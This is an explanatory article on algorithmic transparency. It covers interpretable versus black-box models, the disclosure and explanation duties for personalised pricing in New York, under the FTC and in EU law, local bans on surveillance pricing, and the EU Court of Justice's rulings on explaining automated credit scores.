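# Algorithmic Transparency: The "Glass Box" Goal and the Limits of Opening AI Systems to Oversight

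## What would it mean to replace a black box with a glass box?

Algorithmic transparency is the degree to which outsiders can see and understand how an automated system reaches its results. It has become a concern of consumer and competition law because businesses use these systems to set prices, score borrowers and rank products. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Many lawmakers and scholars want to turn black boxes into glass boxes, which the people entitled to judge them can see into and understand. How much a company would have to disclose, and to whom, depends on what the viewer wants to find out.

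Suppose an online shop offers the same headphones to two customers on the same afternoon, for €94 to one and €79 to the other, because its model has used data about each customer to estimate how likely they are to buy. This is personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, ordered nine companies to supply information about the practice. James (2026) reported in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart, and that the orders are part of a market study, not a case against any of them.

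### Who needs to see what

The customer who saw €94 needs to know first that her price was personal, because otherwise she has no reason to compare it with anyone else's. She will then want to know which facts about her raised the price, whether those facts are correct, and whether she could get the lower price by, say, logging out. The program's source code would not help her with any of these questions.

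A rival shop instead wants to know whether the model tracks its prices and follows them up or down. A manufacturer that sells through the site wants to know whether the software favours the shop's own brand. Both need to know the main factors the software uses and have some account of how the shop applies them to their products. Neither has a good claim to the customers' data, and a rival that could read the whole pricing formula might use it to keep prices high.

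A regulator looks at thousands of customers at once. A single quote of €94 can't show whether people in poorer districts pay more on average, so the regulator needs records of many quotes, the list of inputs and preferably a way to run its own tests. The FTC's orders, for example, require companies to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay, according to James. The companies have 45 days to answer, and the agency can ask a federal court to compel them.

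A court usually has one dispute to decide. It needs the version of the model that the shop was running at the time, the data the shop then held on that customer, and a witness the other side can question. A good average record does not settle the dispute. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), a paper on criminal trials, law professor Garrett and computer scientist Rudin point out that a system may work on average and still have failed in the case at hand.

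Researchers and journalists cannot force anyone to cooperate, so they need enough access to collect quotes in bulk and the freedom to publish what they find. Other audiences depend on them. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022), an article on the European Union's then-proposed AI Act, compares the media, academics and campaign groups to fire alarms because they alert parliaments and other bodies on behalf of people who could not have found the problem themselves.

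### What a trained model is

In older software, a programmer wrote out every rule, so anyone who could read the shop's program would largely know how it sets prices. Reading the program is not enough if it relies on a trained model.

An algorithm is a set of instructions for making a calculation. In machine learning, as Garrett and Rudin explain, an algorithm works through a database of past cases and produces a predictive model, a formula that turns a new observation into a prediction. The shop's past cases are records of earlier visits, showing what the shop knew about the visitor, what price it showed, and whether the visitor bought. Training typically begins with arbitrary values for the parameters, which are the numbers in the formula. The software compares the formula's predictions with what visitors did, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

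The finished model then estimates the probability *q*(*p*, *x*) that a visitor with data *x* will buy at price *p*. If the headphones cost the shop *c*, the program picks the price that maximizes the expected profit, (*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*, *x*). Suppose the headphones cost €50 and the shop considers only two prices, €79 and €94. For the first customer, the model estimates a 50 per cent chance of a sale at €79 and a 40 per cent chance at €94. The expected profit is €14.50 at the lower price and €17.60 at the higher, so she sees €94. For the second customer, the estimates are 50 and 25 per cent. The expected profit at the higher price is then only €11.00, so he sees €79.

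The same code set both customers' prices, and it contains no rule for charging her more. The prices differ because of *q*, which depends on the model's parameters and the data about each customer. If the shop retrains the model on next month's sales, prices may change even though the code hasn't. Someone who reads the code can learn that the program is designed to seek profit, which inputs it uses, and whether prices are capped, but not what the shop will charge anyone.

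Once the parameters are also available, whether a person can understand the model depends on its form. Garrett and Rudin reproduce a scoring sheet from New Mexico for the risk that a defendant awaiting trial will commit a new crime. It assigns up to 13 points, including two for being 22 or younger, three for a charge already pending at the time of the offence, and one for a prior misdemeanour conviction. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one prior misdemeanour conviction scores six, and anyone can check the sum. The sheet is an interpretable model, meaning that its form is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues give small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, as another example, and neural networks as the standard contrast. A neural network feeds the results of each layer of calculations into the next.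 No single parameter sets the surcharge for owning an expensive phone, because the effect of the phone depends on all the other inputs.

Publishing a model is therefore different from making it understandable. Garrett and Rudin note that most public models have formulas too complicated to understand. They also describe the reverse, where a company shares the reasoning behind an individual prediction but withholds the model, so outsiders cannot test its accuracy.

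### Why outsiders cannot see in

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, the viewer's lack of expertise, and complexity that even experts cannot understand. The distinction is useful mainly because the remedies differ.

If a company could show how its system works but chooses not to, a legal duty to disclose the material is enough, with confidentiality terms if necessary. New York City's medical examiner used a program to interpret mixtures of DNA in criminal cases. The program wasn't designed to be incomprehensible, but the office refused to show its code to the defence. Garrett and Rudin recount that after a federal judge ordered the office to hand over the code, experts found serious flaws in it, and the program went out of use.

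Giving that code to the defendants themselves would have achieved little, since most people cannot read a program. They need engineers on an agency's staff, expert witnesses and consumer groups to read it for them, and someone to explain the result in ordinary language. To the complaint that raw material is useless to citizens, Busuioc and colleagues reply that lawyers, academics and campaign groups can study it for them and publicly contest a company's or a government's reading of it.

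A court order or a better-qualified viewer is not enough when even the engineers who built the model cannot understand it. The company could replace it with an interpretable model. It could also keep the model and compute a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the fact for a model that is not itself interpretable, but someone would have to check that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computed. Or an auditor could test the model's outputs without examining how it works inside. In *The Black Box Society*, a book about secrecy in finance and internet companies, Pasquale (2015) proposes that regulators limit complexity directly when financiers respond to transparency rules with more complex transactions that add little efficiency.

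In practice, the sources of opacity combine, and a company can replace one with another. Pasquale gives the example of a firm that answers a request for information with 30 million pages. The firm has withheld nothing, but the investigator is no closer to the answer. A remedy aimed at the wrong source is mostly wasted. Research on explaining neural networks doesn't help if the shop's model is a points sheet in a locked drawer, and publishing the model does almost nothing for customers if it is a neural network with millions of parameters.

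### The two metaphors

"Black box" was a term for military equipment before it became a criticism. *Looking inside the black box* (2025), a study of the expression in German-language journalism, repeats one account of its origin in the Second World War. According to that account, British physicists sent a new magnetron, a component for high-performance radar, to the United States via Canada, hidden in a sealed black metal box. Harvard Design Magazine's *Black Box* instead traces the term to the primitive computers that guided the night raids of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command. It credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with bringing the term into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Neither account establishes which use came first.

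Programmers still use "black box" to describe a convenience. Someone who calls a square-root function needs to know what it returns, but not how it computes the result. Journalists use the phrase more negatively. *Looking inside the black box* distinguishes four uses in 288 articles from 2020 to 2022: a technical term, a thing nobody understands, a means of intentionally obscuring something, and concealment with malicious intent. A critic who calls a shop's pricing model a black box may therefore be accusing the shop of hiding something, or only saying that neural networks are hard to interpret.

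Pasquale did most to give the phrase "black box" its political sense. He used both of its meanings, the recording device in an aeroplane and the system whose workings are mysterious, because he thought that companies record people's lives in detail and that people cannot see what the companies do with the records. He also compared this to a one-way mirror. His examples include internet retailers that quote different prices to different buyers. He defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", and in technology companies he blamed it more on secrecy and scale than on complexity. His account fits a shop with a hidden points sheet better than a large neural network, where it is less clear how much of the incomprehensibility can be remedied.

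Rubel (2016), reviewing *The Black Box Society*, questioned what the metaphor contributes. Obscurity in credit scoring, search and finance has different causes and matters for different reasons, so these are not obviously one problem. He also separated two reasons for wanting transparency. The first is a prediction, which could be false, that people would use the information to their benefit. The second is that respect for people requires that secret algorithms not govern their lives, which would hold even if nobody gained anything. In the headphones example, if shoppers ignore notices about personalised prices, only the second reason still supports the notices.

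"Glass box" names both a kind of model and an aim of regulation. Some writers apply the technical term even to a complex model paired with a simpler approximation as a post-hoc explanation. Garrett and Rudin reserve it for interpretable models, because post-hoc explanations can be wrong and different methods for producing them regularly disagree. They argue that legislation should require interpretable models for most police uses in criminal investigations and place a heavy burden on any government that wants an exception. In support, they dispute the claim that black boxes predict better. Their proposal covers only criminal justice. Extending it to commercial uses, such as setting the price of headphones, would take a separate argument, because nobody's liberty is at stake there and the constitutional rights they invoke bind governments rather than private sellers.

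An interpretable model is still a black box to customers if it runs on a locked server, so using one does not guarantee transparency. It is harder to say whether a company with a complex model could meet the regulatory goal through documents, tests and explanations.

### Disclosure, explanation and the levels of transparency

Disclosure means handing over material such as data, documents, code or test results. An explanation is an account of how a system or decision works, written by or for the party that runs it. Busuioc and colleagues build their article on this difference, and their concern is who controls the content. When the shop tells the customer that "prices reflect demand", the shop has chosen the words, and she has nothing to check them against. When it gives a regulator its log of quotes, it has far less control over what the regulator learns. Busuioc and colleagues complain that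 debate about AI has let explanation replace disclosure, which allows the box to stay shut. They grant that raw material is harder to use than an explanation.

Almada, one of the three, later took a more balanced view in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Explanations can be manipulated, but publishing source code may add little or nothing to anyone's understanding. He concludes that explanations are trustworthy only if the company also discloses how it develops and uses its system. That seems right for the shop, because a customer can reasonably rely on its stated reasons if someone with access to its records could detect false ones.

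Accountability goes further: it requires an actor to answer for its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Busuioc and colleagues argue that accountability cannot work without disclosure, and cite the Dutch tax authorities' use of a learning algorithm to assess childcare benefits. The system disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, with ruinous results for many families. People who tried to challenge it were told that even the officials who had to answer for the system could not access the algorithm's inputs.

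Between a bare notice and the full program lie several levels of transparency, which expose progressively more of the system.

| Level | What the headphone shop would provide | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that an algorithm set this price from personal data | The customer |
| Main factors | The kinds of data that move prices, and roughly how much | Customers, sellers, rivals |
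| Reasons for one decision | Why this customer saw €94 | The customer, a court |
| Technical documentation | Records of the training data, design choices, tests and later changes | A regulator, a court's expert |
| Access for testing | A way to submit invented customers and record the prices | A regulator, researchers, the press |
| Code or parameters | The program and the trained numbers | Experts working for a regulator or court |

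When a company tells people that it uses an algorithm, lists the main factors the algorithm weighs, or gives reasons for an individual decision, it is explaining the system in its own words. Technical documentation falls between these explanations and direct access to the system. The company hands over the documents, but it also wrote them, and a memo that engineers wrote for each other is better evidence than one they wrote for the regulator. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can examine the code, parameters and inner computations.

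A higher level does not automatically include the benefits of the lower ones. An expert who has every parameter of a neural network can reproduce the €94 to the cent but still be unable to tell the customer why she got it. A journalist who can only submit invented customers may find out by changing one detail at a time, such as the phone, the postcode or the hour of the visit.

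## What must shoppers be told when an algorithm sets their price?

The customer who saw €94 for her headphones first needed to know that the price was specific to her. New York State now requires sellers to disclose this. Under the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect on 10 November 2025, a business that uses an algorithm and a shopper's own data to set her price must display this sentence with the price, in capitals: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The business may still personalise prices. If it omits the sentence, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

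New York's Division of the Budget justified the disclosure rule by calling personalised pricing an opaque practice that "strips consumers of their ability to comparison shop", as quoted in National Law Review's *National Retail Federation Files Suit Against New York*. When prices are personalised, a shopper can no longer safely assume that she could buy the headphones for the €79 her friend paid last week.

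The European Union has had a similar duty since May 2022. Article 6(1)(ea) of its Consumer Rights Directive requires online traders to tell consumers, before they commit to the contract, "that the price was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". Traders must do this clearly but can choose the words, so the notice can be gentler than the sentence New York requires. Neither rule requires sellers to reveal which data they used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. Neither rule covers dynamic pricing, in which a shop responds to demand by changing the price for everybody, such as charging more for headphones on a busy afternoon.

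On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which also concerns consumer law, together with a Simplification Directive. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted either text, so Article 6(1)(ea) remains the rule on personalised prices.

### The free-speech challenge to New York's sentence

The National Retail Federation, a trade body for American retailers, sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, before the state could enforce the law. It argued that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to silence people, also limits its power to make them speak. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the federation called the required sentence a "misleading and ominous warning". It said its members use purchase histories, shopping carts and postcodes to help customers save money. A regular customer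 who gets a few dollars off her usual coffee would see the same capitalised sentence as someone being overcharged, and might well conclude that the shop was cheating her.

American courts apply different tests to such claims, and the choice of test strongly affects the outcome. A state that restricts advertising must normally show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The Supreme Court set an easier test for compulsory disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" without mentioning that losing clients would still owe court costs. Under that test, a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its terms if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly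 burdensome.

Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal district court in Manhattan, applied the *Zauderer* test and dismissed the case in October 2025. In the reasoning reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, he explained that the law applies only when a seller has used an algorithm and personal data to set the price, so the sentence is accurate whenever a seller has to display it. The federation had itself acknowledged that its members' algorithms analyse customer data to produce prices. It cited decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that a literally true statement can still mislead and so fail to count as purely factual. Rakoff noted that the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind him, had no similar precedent, and found that the federation would lose even if the Ninth Circuit decisions were right.

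New York had held off enforcement while the suit was pending. Rakoff dismissed it with prejudice, meaning the federation cannot simply refile it, so the duty became enforceable. Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* (2025) explained the change to the law firm's clients the next day.

The National Retail Federation appealed and filed its opening brief, *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026), on 7 January. Six days later the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a free-market legal group, urged the Second Circuit to reverse. The summary of WLF's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) focuses on the disagreement about tests, arguing that Rakoff used the wrong standard of review and that New York never showed that personalised offers harm the public. The argument about harm is much stronger under the stricter test than under *Zauderer*. The state answered on 10 February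 with the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026), and EPIC, a privacy organisation, supported it a week later with its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026). The appeal was still pending in early December 2026, with no reported ruling.

Rakoff's point about accuracy is hard to rebut, though it is limited. The federation's better argument is about what shoppers will infer. That is a question of fact, and a judge who dismisses a case at the outset hears no evidence on it.

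### The FTC's proposal: notice with reasons

The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, issued on 19 August 2026, would require more than a bare notice. Where shoppers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data, the seller should clearly disclose that it does, on what basis, and what types of data are involved. In the FTC's example of a notice that would probably pass, the retailer tells the customer that the price reflects her estimated willingness to pay, based on her earlier purchases under the same login. Calling the price "specially selected" would probably be misleading. The sentence New York requires would also fall short, because it mentions personal data without saying what kind.

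Congress has not given the FTC a specific law on personalised pricing to enforce, so the agency relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. It argues that hidden personalisation is likely to violate Section 5 in one of two ways.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and if the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect what she does. A seller can deceive by saying nothing, because a shopper who opens a product page expects to see the same price as everyone else. The FTC considers the omission material because a shopper who knew her price was personalized could try a private browsing session or a virtual private network (which disguises where she is connecting from), buy elsewhere, or not buy at all. A seller can also deceive with a half-truth. In the FTC's example, a shopper mistakes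 a personal price for a loyalty discount when the seller has actually raised it using data about her income.

Unfairness, by contrast, requires a practice to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The higher price is the injury, and concealment makes it hard to avoid. The FTC argues that sellers could achieve any benefits of personalised pricing without hiding it. The agency therefore compares secret personalisation with open personalisation, and never has to decide whether either is better than one price for all. But the argument on materiality assumes shoppers will change their behaviour once they know. If many of them start disguising themselves, sellers will find it harder to identify the people who need a discount, and some of the benefits will be lost.

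The proposed duty is also limited because it depends on what shoppers expect, which the FTC infers largely from how businesses have priced in the past. The FTC accepts that people expect the price of insurance and credit to vary with the individual, and rides to cost more when few cars are nearby. If personalised prices became normal for groceries, shoppers could less easily claim that they expected a uniform price, so the duty would weaken as the practice spread.

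In a footnote, the FTC also declines to take a position on whether personalised pricing can be unfair even when the seller fully discloses it. The practices it says would worry it without adequate disclosure include a hotel charging more because the guest is travelling to a funeral, and a ride company charging more because data suggest that the passenger has a life-threatening emergency. If the ride company disclosed its reason, the passenger would know why the trip to hospital cost more but would still have to take it. By the FTC's own test, she could not reasonably have avoided the injury, so there is a respectable argument that the practice would remain unfair.

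The statement would not bind anyone, either. The FTC would still have to prove a violation of an existing law in each case. The FTC also concedes that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the statement, and the comment period ended on 25 September, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. The statement was still a proposal in early December 2026.

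The FTC's proposed policy statement could matter beyond the agency's own cases. *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that many state consumer laws draw on Section 5 to define an unfair or deceptive practice, and that consumers can generally sue under those laws themselves. Critics of regulation are less supportive of the guidance. *Fine Print for Every Price* (Truth on the Market, 2026), a commentary whose subtitle calls it "one-size-fits-all", describes an earlier FTC initiative on commercial data that never led to a rule and considers that the best possible outcome.

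### Does a label help the buyer?

Suppose a headphone shop personalises every price and labels each one as personalised. A customer charged €94 sees the same label as a customer charged €79, so neither can tell from it who got the better deal. On this view, a label without a comparison price leaves buyers more suspicious but no better informed.

A shopper could also easily take the label to mean that she is paying extra, and be wrong. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, whose 2023 study the FTC cites, ran a randomised pricing experiment at an online recruitment company and used the results to construct personalised prices. Under those prices, customers as a group did worse than under the best single price, but more than 60 per cent of them did better. In a market like that one, most buyers who assumed they were paying extra would be wrong. The customers were employers buying job advertisements,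 however, so the proportion may not carry over to shoppers.

Naming the type of data used to set a price doesn't tell shoppers whether that data raised or lowered it. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation of the retailer Target's app, in which a 55-inch television cost $499 when the shopper was inside a store and $599 in the car park. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Californian prosecutors, which Target paid $5 million to settle in 2022, but reports that prices were lower in the car park. If reporters who have looked into the matter can disagree about where prices were lower, a shopper won't be able to work it out from the notice "this price uses your location".

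A buyer can benefit from knowing that there may be another price, even if she doesn't know what it is. Suppose she sees the label and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a second look, from a private window or another device, will turn up the headphones for €15 less. Looking is then worth €4.50 to her on average, so she should do it if it takes a few minutes that she values at €2. The customer who already has the €79 price may make the same calculation, look, and find nothing, in which case he has lost time worth €2 because of the label. Whether the label helps shoppers overall depends on how often a second look succeeds.

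Shoppers can sometimes get a lower price by changing what a site can detect about them. Smalley reports that a journalist at a San Francisco news outlet found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms after changing a web browser's location to Phoenix or the Midwest. But if a shop ties prices to an account, or quotes its highest price to visitors it knows nothing about, a private window will show the same price or a higher one. The FTC lists private browsing and similar steps as ways to avoid a higher price, but doesn't estimate how often they work. Its demand that shoppers be told the basis for a price and the types of data used would help them decide what to try. A shopper who learns that her past purchases raised the price knows that logging out is worth a try, and one who learns that the data about her are wrong can try to correct them.

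Labels might also help shoppers by increasing competition. If enough customers dislike them, a rival can advertise a single price for everyone, which benefits even people who never read labels. But this could backfire. In a 2024 paper the FTC also cites, Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can.

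The obvious remedy is to show a comparison price, such as the average that other customers paid that week, but New York's law, the EU directive and the FTC's proposal do not require one. Somebody would have to decide whose purchases and which week to count, and a shop could advertise a "usual" price of €129 that hardly anyone pays. American law already treats such a false claim as deceptive, as the FTC notes, citing a 1965 Supreme Court decision, so this difficulty seems manageable. However, rivals' pricing software could also read a published average.

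The evidence on how people respond to disclosure is too limited to justify either side's confidence. In *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* (2021), the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reported laboratory experiments in Ireland and Chile. Disclosures did little to help participants notice or understand that a price was personalised, and had no significant effect on what they bought. If that holds outside the laboratory, New York's disclosure will neither help shoppers compare prices nor scare them away from discounts. But New Yorkers may respond differently from the participants because they will be spending their monthly grocery budgets and will see the same sentence repeatedly.

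Studies of fairness suggest that people mind personalised pricing once they understand it. A 2020 study by Anna Priester and colleagues, cited by the FTC, found that consumers judge prices based on an individual's personal information to be less fair than prices set for broader groups from less identifying information. In the New York case, this supports both the federation's claim that the sentence will put customers off and the state's claim that the information matters to them. But the study measured opinions, and people may still pay a price they think is unfair. A stronger test would compare what the same retailers' customers bought in New York and in a neighbouring state without the label, before and after November 2025.

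### From labels to bans

Several American states and cities have banned the practice, at least for some goods, and no longer rely on how shoppers respond. The bans differ a good deal in what they cover and when they start.

| Place | What the ban covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services that use personal data to charge a consumer more for food | In force since 1 October 2026 |
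| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services; other businesses must disclose personalised pricing at the point of sale | Enacted in May 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and other food | Enacted in July 2026, applies from 1 August 2027 |
| Seattle | Groceries | Signed into law in October 2026 |
| New York City | Goods and services, online and in stores, with an exemption for certain regulated activity | Passed by the Council on 12 November 2026, awaiting the mayor's signature |
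| New York State | Goods and services, online and in stores, with some exceptions | Passed by the legislature in June 2026, awaiting the governor's decision |

Lent and colleagues describe Connecticut's law as a ban for all retailers, while Wilson Sonsini calls it similar to Maryland's, which applies only to food. Lent and colleagues summarise Maryland's law as a ban on using personal data to set higher prices, so a supermarket there can presumably still use the data to lower them. New Jersey's law is the first state law to let consumers sue over personalised prices. In the summer of 2026, Lent and colleagues counted more than 50 further bills in 26 states, and several in Congress.

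The New York City Council passed its bill 44 to 5, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed it. The bill's definition covers any price set wholly or partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). The city's consumer agency could fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation. The state bill, the One Fair Price Act, has almost the same definition, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), but its penalties are much higher, at up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or the profit from the violation if that is greater. Only the attorney general could enforce it, because during negotiations legislators removed a provision that would have let individuals sue.

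A ban would protect shoppers regardless of how well they use information. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that consumers have always had the advantage of being essentially anonymous when a seller sets its price. With a label, shoppers learn only that they have lost this advantage, while a ban would restore it, even for those too hurried or too ill to look elsewhere.

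Whether the ban also lowers her price depends on who else is shopping. In the headphone example, both customers are equally likely to buy at €79, but at €94, where the shop makes €44 on a sale, her chance of buying is 40 per cent and his is 25 per cent. Let *a* be the share of visitors who resemble her. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, its expected earnings per visitor are €14.50 at €79, whatever the mix, and 44 × [0.40*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*)] = 11 + 6.6*a* euros at €94. The higher price is more profitable once *a* exceeds about 53 per cent. With an even mix of customers, the ban lowers her price to €79 and leaves his unchanged. If 60 per cent of visitors are like her, the shop charges everyone €94, so her price stays the same and his rises from €79.

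The Partnership for New York City, a business group, argued in its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* that the city's bill, as introduced, would cover any pricing decision that involved customer data, and that the legal risk would discourage companies from offering even the discounts it allowed. It also objected that companies would have to comply with city and state laws at once. The city and state bills now both exempt "bona fide" discounts, and their definitions closely match, which somewhat weakens the objection about double compliance.

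The exemption for discounts could let shops keep charging customers different prices. A shop that may not quote €94 to one customer and €79 to another can set a list price of €94 and send the second customer a €15 coupon. If the coupon counts as a genuine discount, both customers pay what they paid before. The Council says, in a press release that Smalley quotes, that exempt discounts must be "legitimate and transparent", and gives loyalty programmes and reductions for veterans and students as examples. Anyone can find out the conditions of a student discount, but that is harder for a coupon that a model sends to people it predicts are likely to leave without buying. How much the ban changes will probably depend on how the city treats such coupons.

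To enforce the rule, inspectors will need to know what data went into a price. Smalley notes that public evidence of surveillance pricing is limited, even in the industries people suspect most. The Council's evidence included a whistleblower's claim that a ride company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Kim reports that many of the companies under suspicion have denied personalising prices. A city inspector who compares two customers' prices can see a difference but can't tell whether personal data or a shortage of cars caused it.

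The One Fair Price Act would keep a disclosure duty for dynamic pricing. A business whose algorithm changes prices more than once a day, without using personal data, would have to disclose that it does so, how often prices may change, and which conditions affect them. The act would replace the 2025 label for personalised prices with the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill and had not signed it by mid-November, when advocates told Smalley they feared she might sign it but have it weakened by amendment. Loeb & Loeb expect it to take effect 180 days after it becomes law, around the end of June 2027 if she signs at the deadline. New York law would then no longer require the sentence that the retailers are fighting in the Second Circuit, possibly before the judges have decided whether the state could require it.

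## What explanation is owed to a person refused credit by an automated system?

In both the European Union and the United States, the law entitles a person refused credit to some explanation of why. Laws on personalised pricing generally require only that shoppers be told an algorithm used their data. An American lender must name the main factors that counted against the applicant. In the EU, the company that scored the applicant may have to explain how it got from the applicant's data to the result. The leading case on what that explanation requires arose from a phone contract.

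### Ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit ratings.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". People subject to automated decisions have a right to this information under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the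 company had not told her enough.

CK still got no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already complied, although the company had sent her nothing new. She sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included the data the company had processed, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her on each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data received the same value. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

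The Vienna court had particular reason to want such a check because the score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed a very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her as a bad risk. The company may have described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal. The judges referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, which replied on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

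### What the Court required

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to have an individual decision explained. The word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding preamble, and Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in a 2017 article that the regulation created no such right. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) does give "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for that person. It reasoned that people cannot properly use their right under Article 22(3) to contest an automated decision and put their own point of view unless they know the reasons for the decision.

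The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them. If the operator acted on a different profile from the one CK received, she can demand the real one, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at that result. Because the explanation must cover the method the company actually used, a general statement about equal weighting is not enough if the calculation behind the refusal worked differently.

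The Court required less disclosure than the expert had. It held that a company cannot satisfy the duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK might still not have known what to say in her defence if she had received the whole algorithm. A firm that scores people with a neural network therefore cannot just send them the parameters, but it also cannot refuse to explain the score because the network is too complex to follow.

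The Court suggested that one way to meet the standard is to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years. A short, plain sentence like this can show her what mattered without disclosing the formula, and give her something to dispute. But the Court left it to the judges in Vienna to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case.

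A counterfactual also leaves out a lot. A company can usually find several changes that would have reversed a refusal, and it can disclose the least embarrassing one. A woman who learns that a longer stay at her address would have helped does not learn whether the company also used her sex, one of the examples of data on the expert's list. The duty to identify the data used is therefore needed to provide information that the counterfactual can't.

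### Trade secrets go to the judge

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow this. Secrecy is a legitimate interest mentioned in the GDPR's preamble, but the preamble also says that protecting it should not lead to a refusal of all information. Someone has to weigh the interests in each case, and a national law cannot fix the answer in advance.

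A company that considers part of the explanation secret must now give the contested material to the data protection authority or the court. That body, rather than the company, weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. An official who has the formula can also check the company's explanation against it.

It is less clear how far this helps the applicant. The Vienna court had asked what rights CK should have if only the judge sees the secret material, and the Court of Justice gave no detailed answer. In trade secret cases, EU law lets judges restrict documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A similar arrangement would let CK's lawyer argue about the formula without making it public. She would still have to bring a complaint or a lawsuit first, and few people will do that over a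 €10 phone contract.

### Why the scoring company has to answer

Article 15(1)(h) gives a right to an explanation in cases of automated decision-making. Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that it had made no decision, since it had supplied a number and the phone operator had refused the contract. This would have been a strong defence if the Court of Justice of the EU had not already rejected it in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

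A lender refused a man credit because of his score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. He asked the agency how it had calculated the score and wanted it to erase data about him, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22 to apply, but it was unclear whether a score could be a decision.

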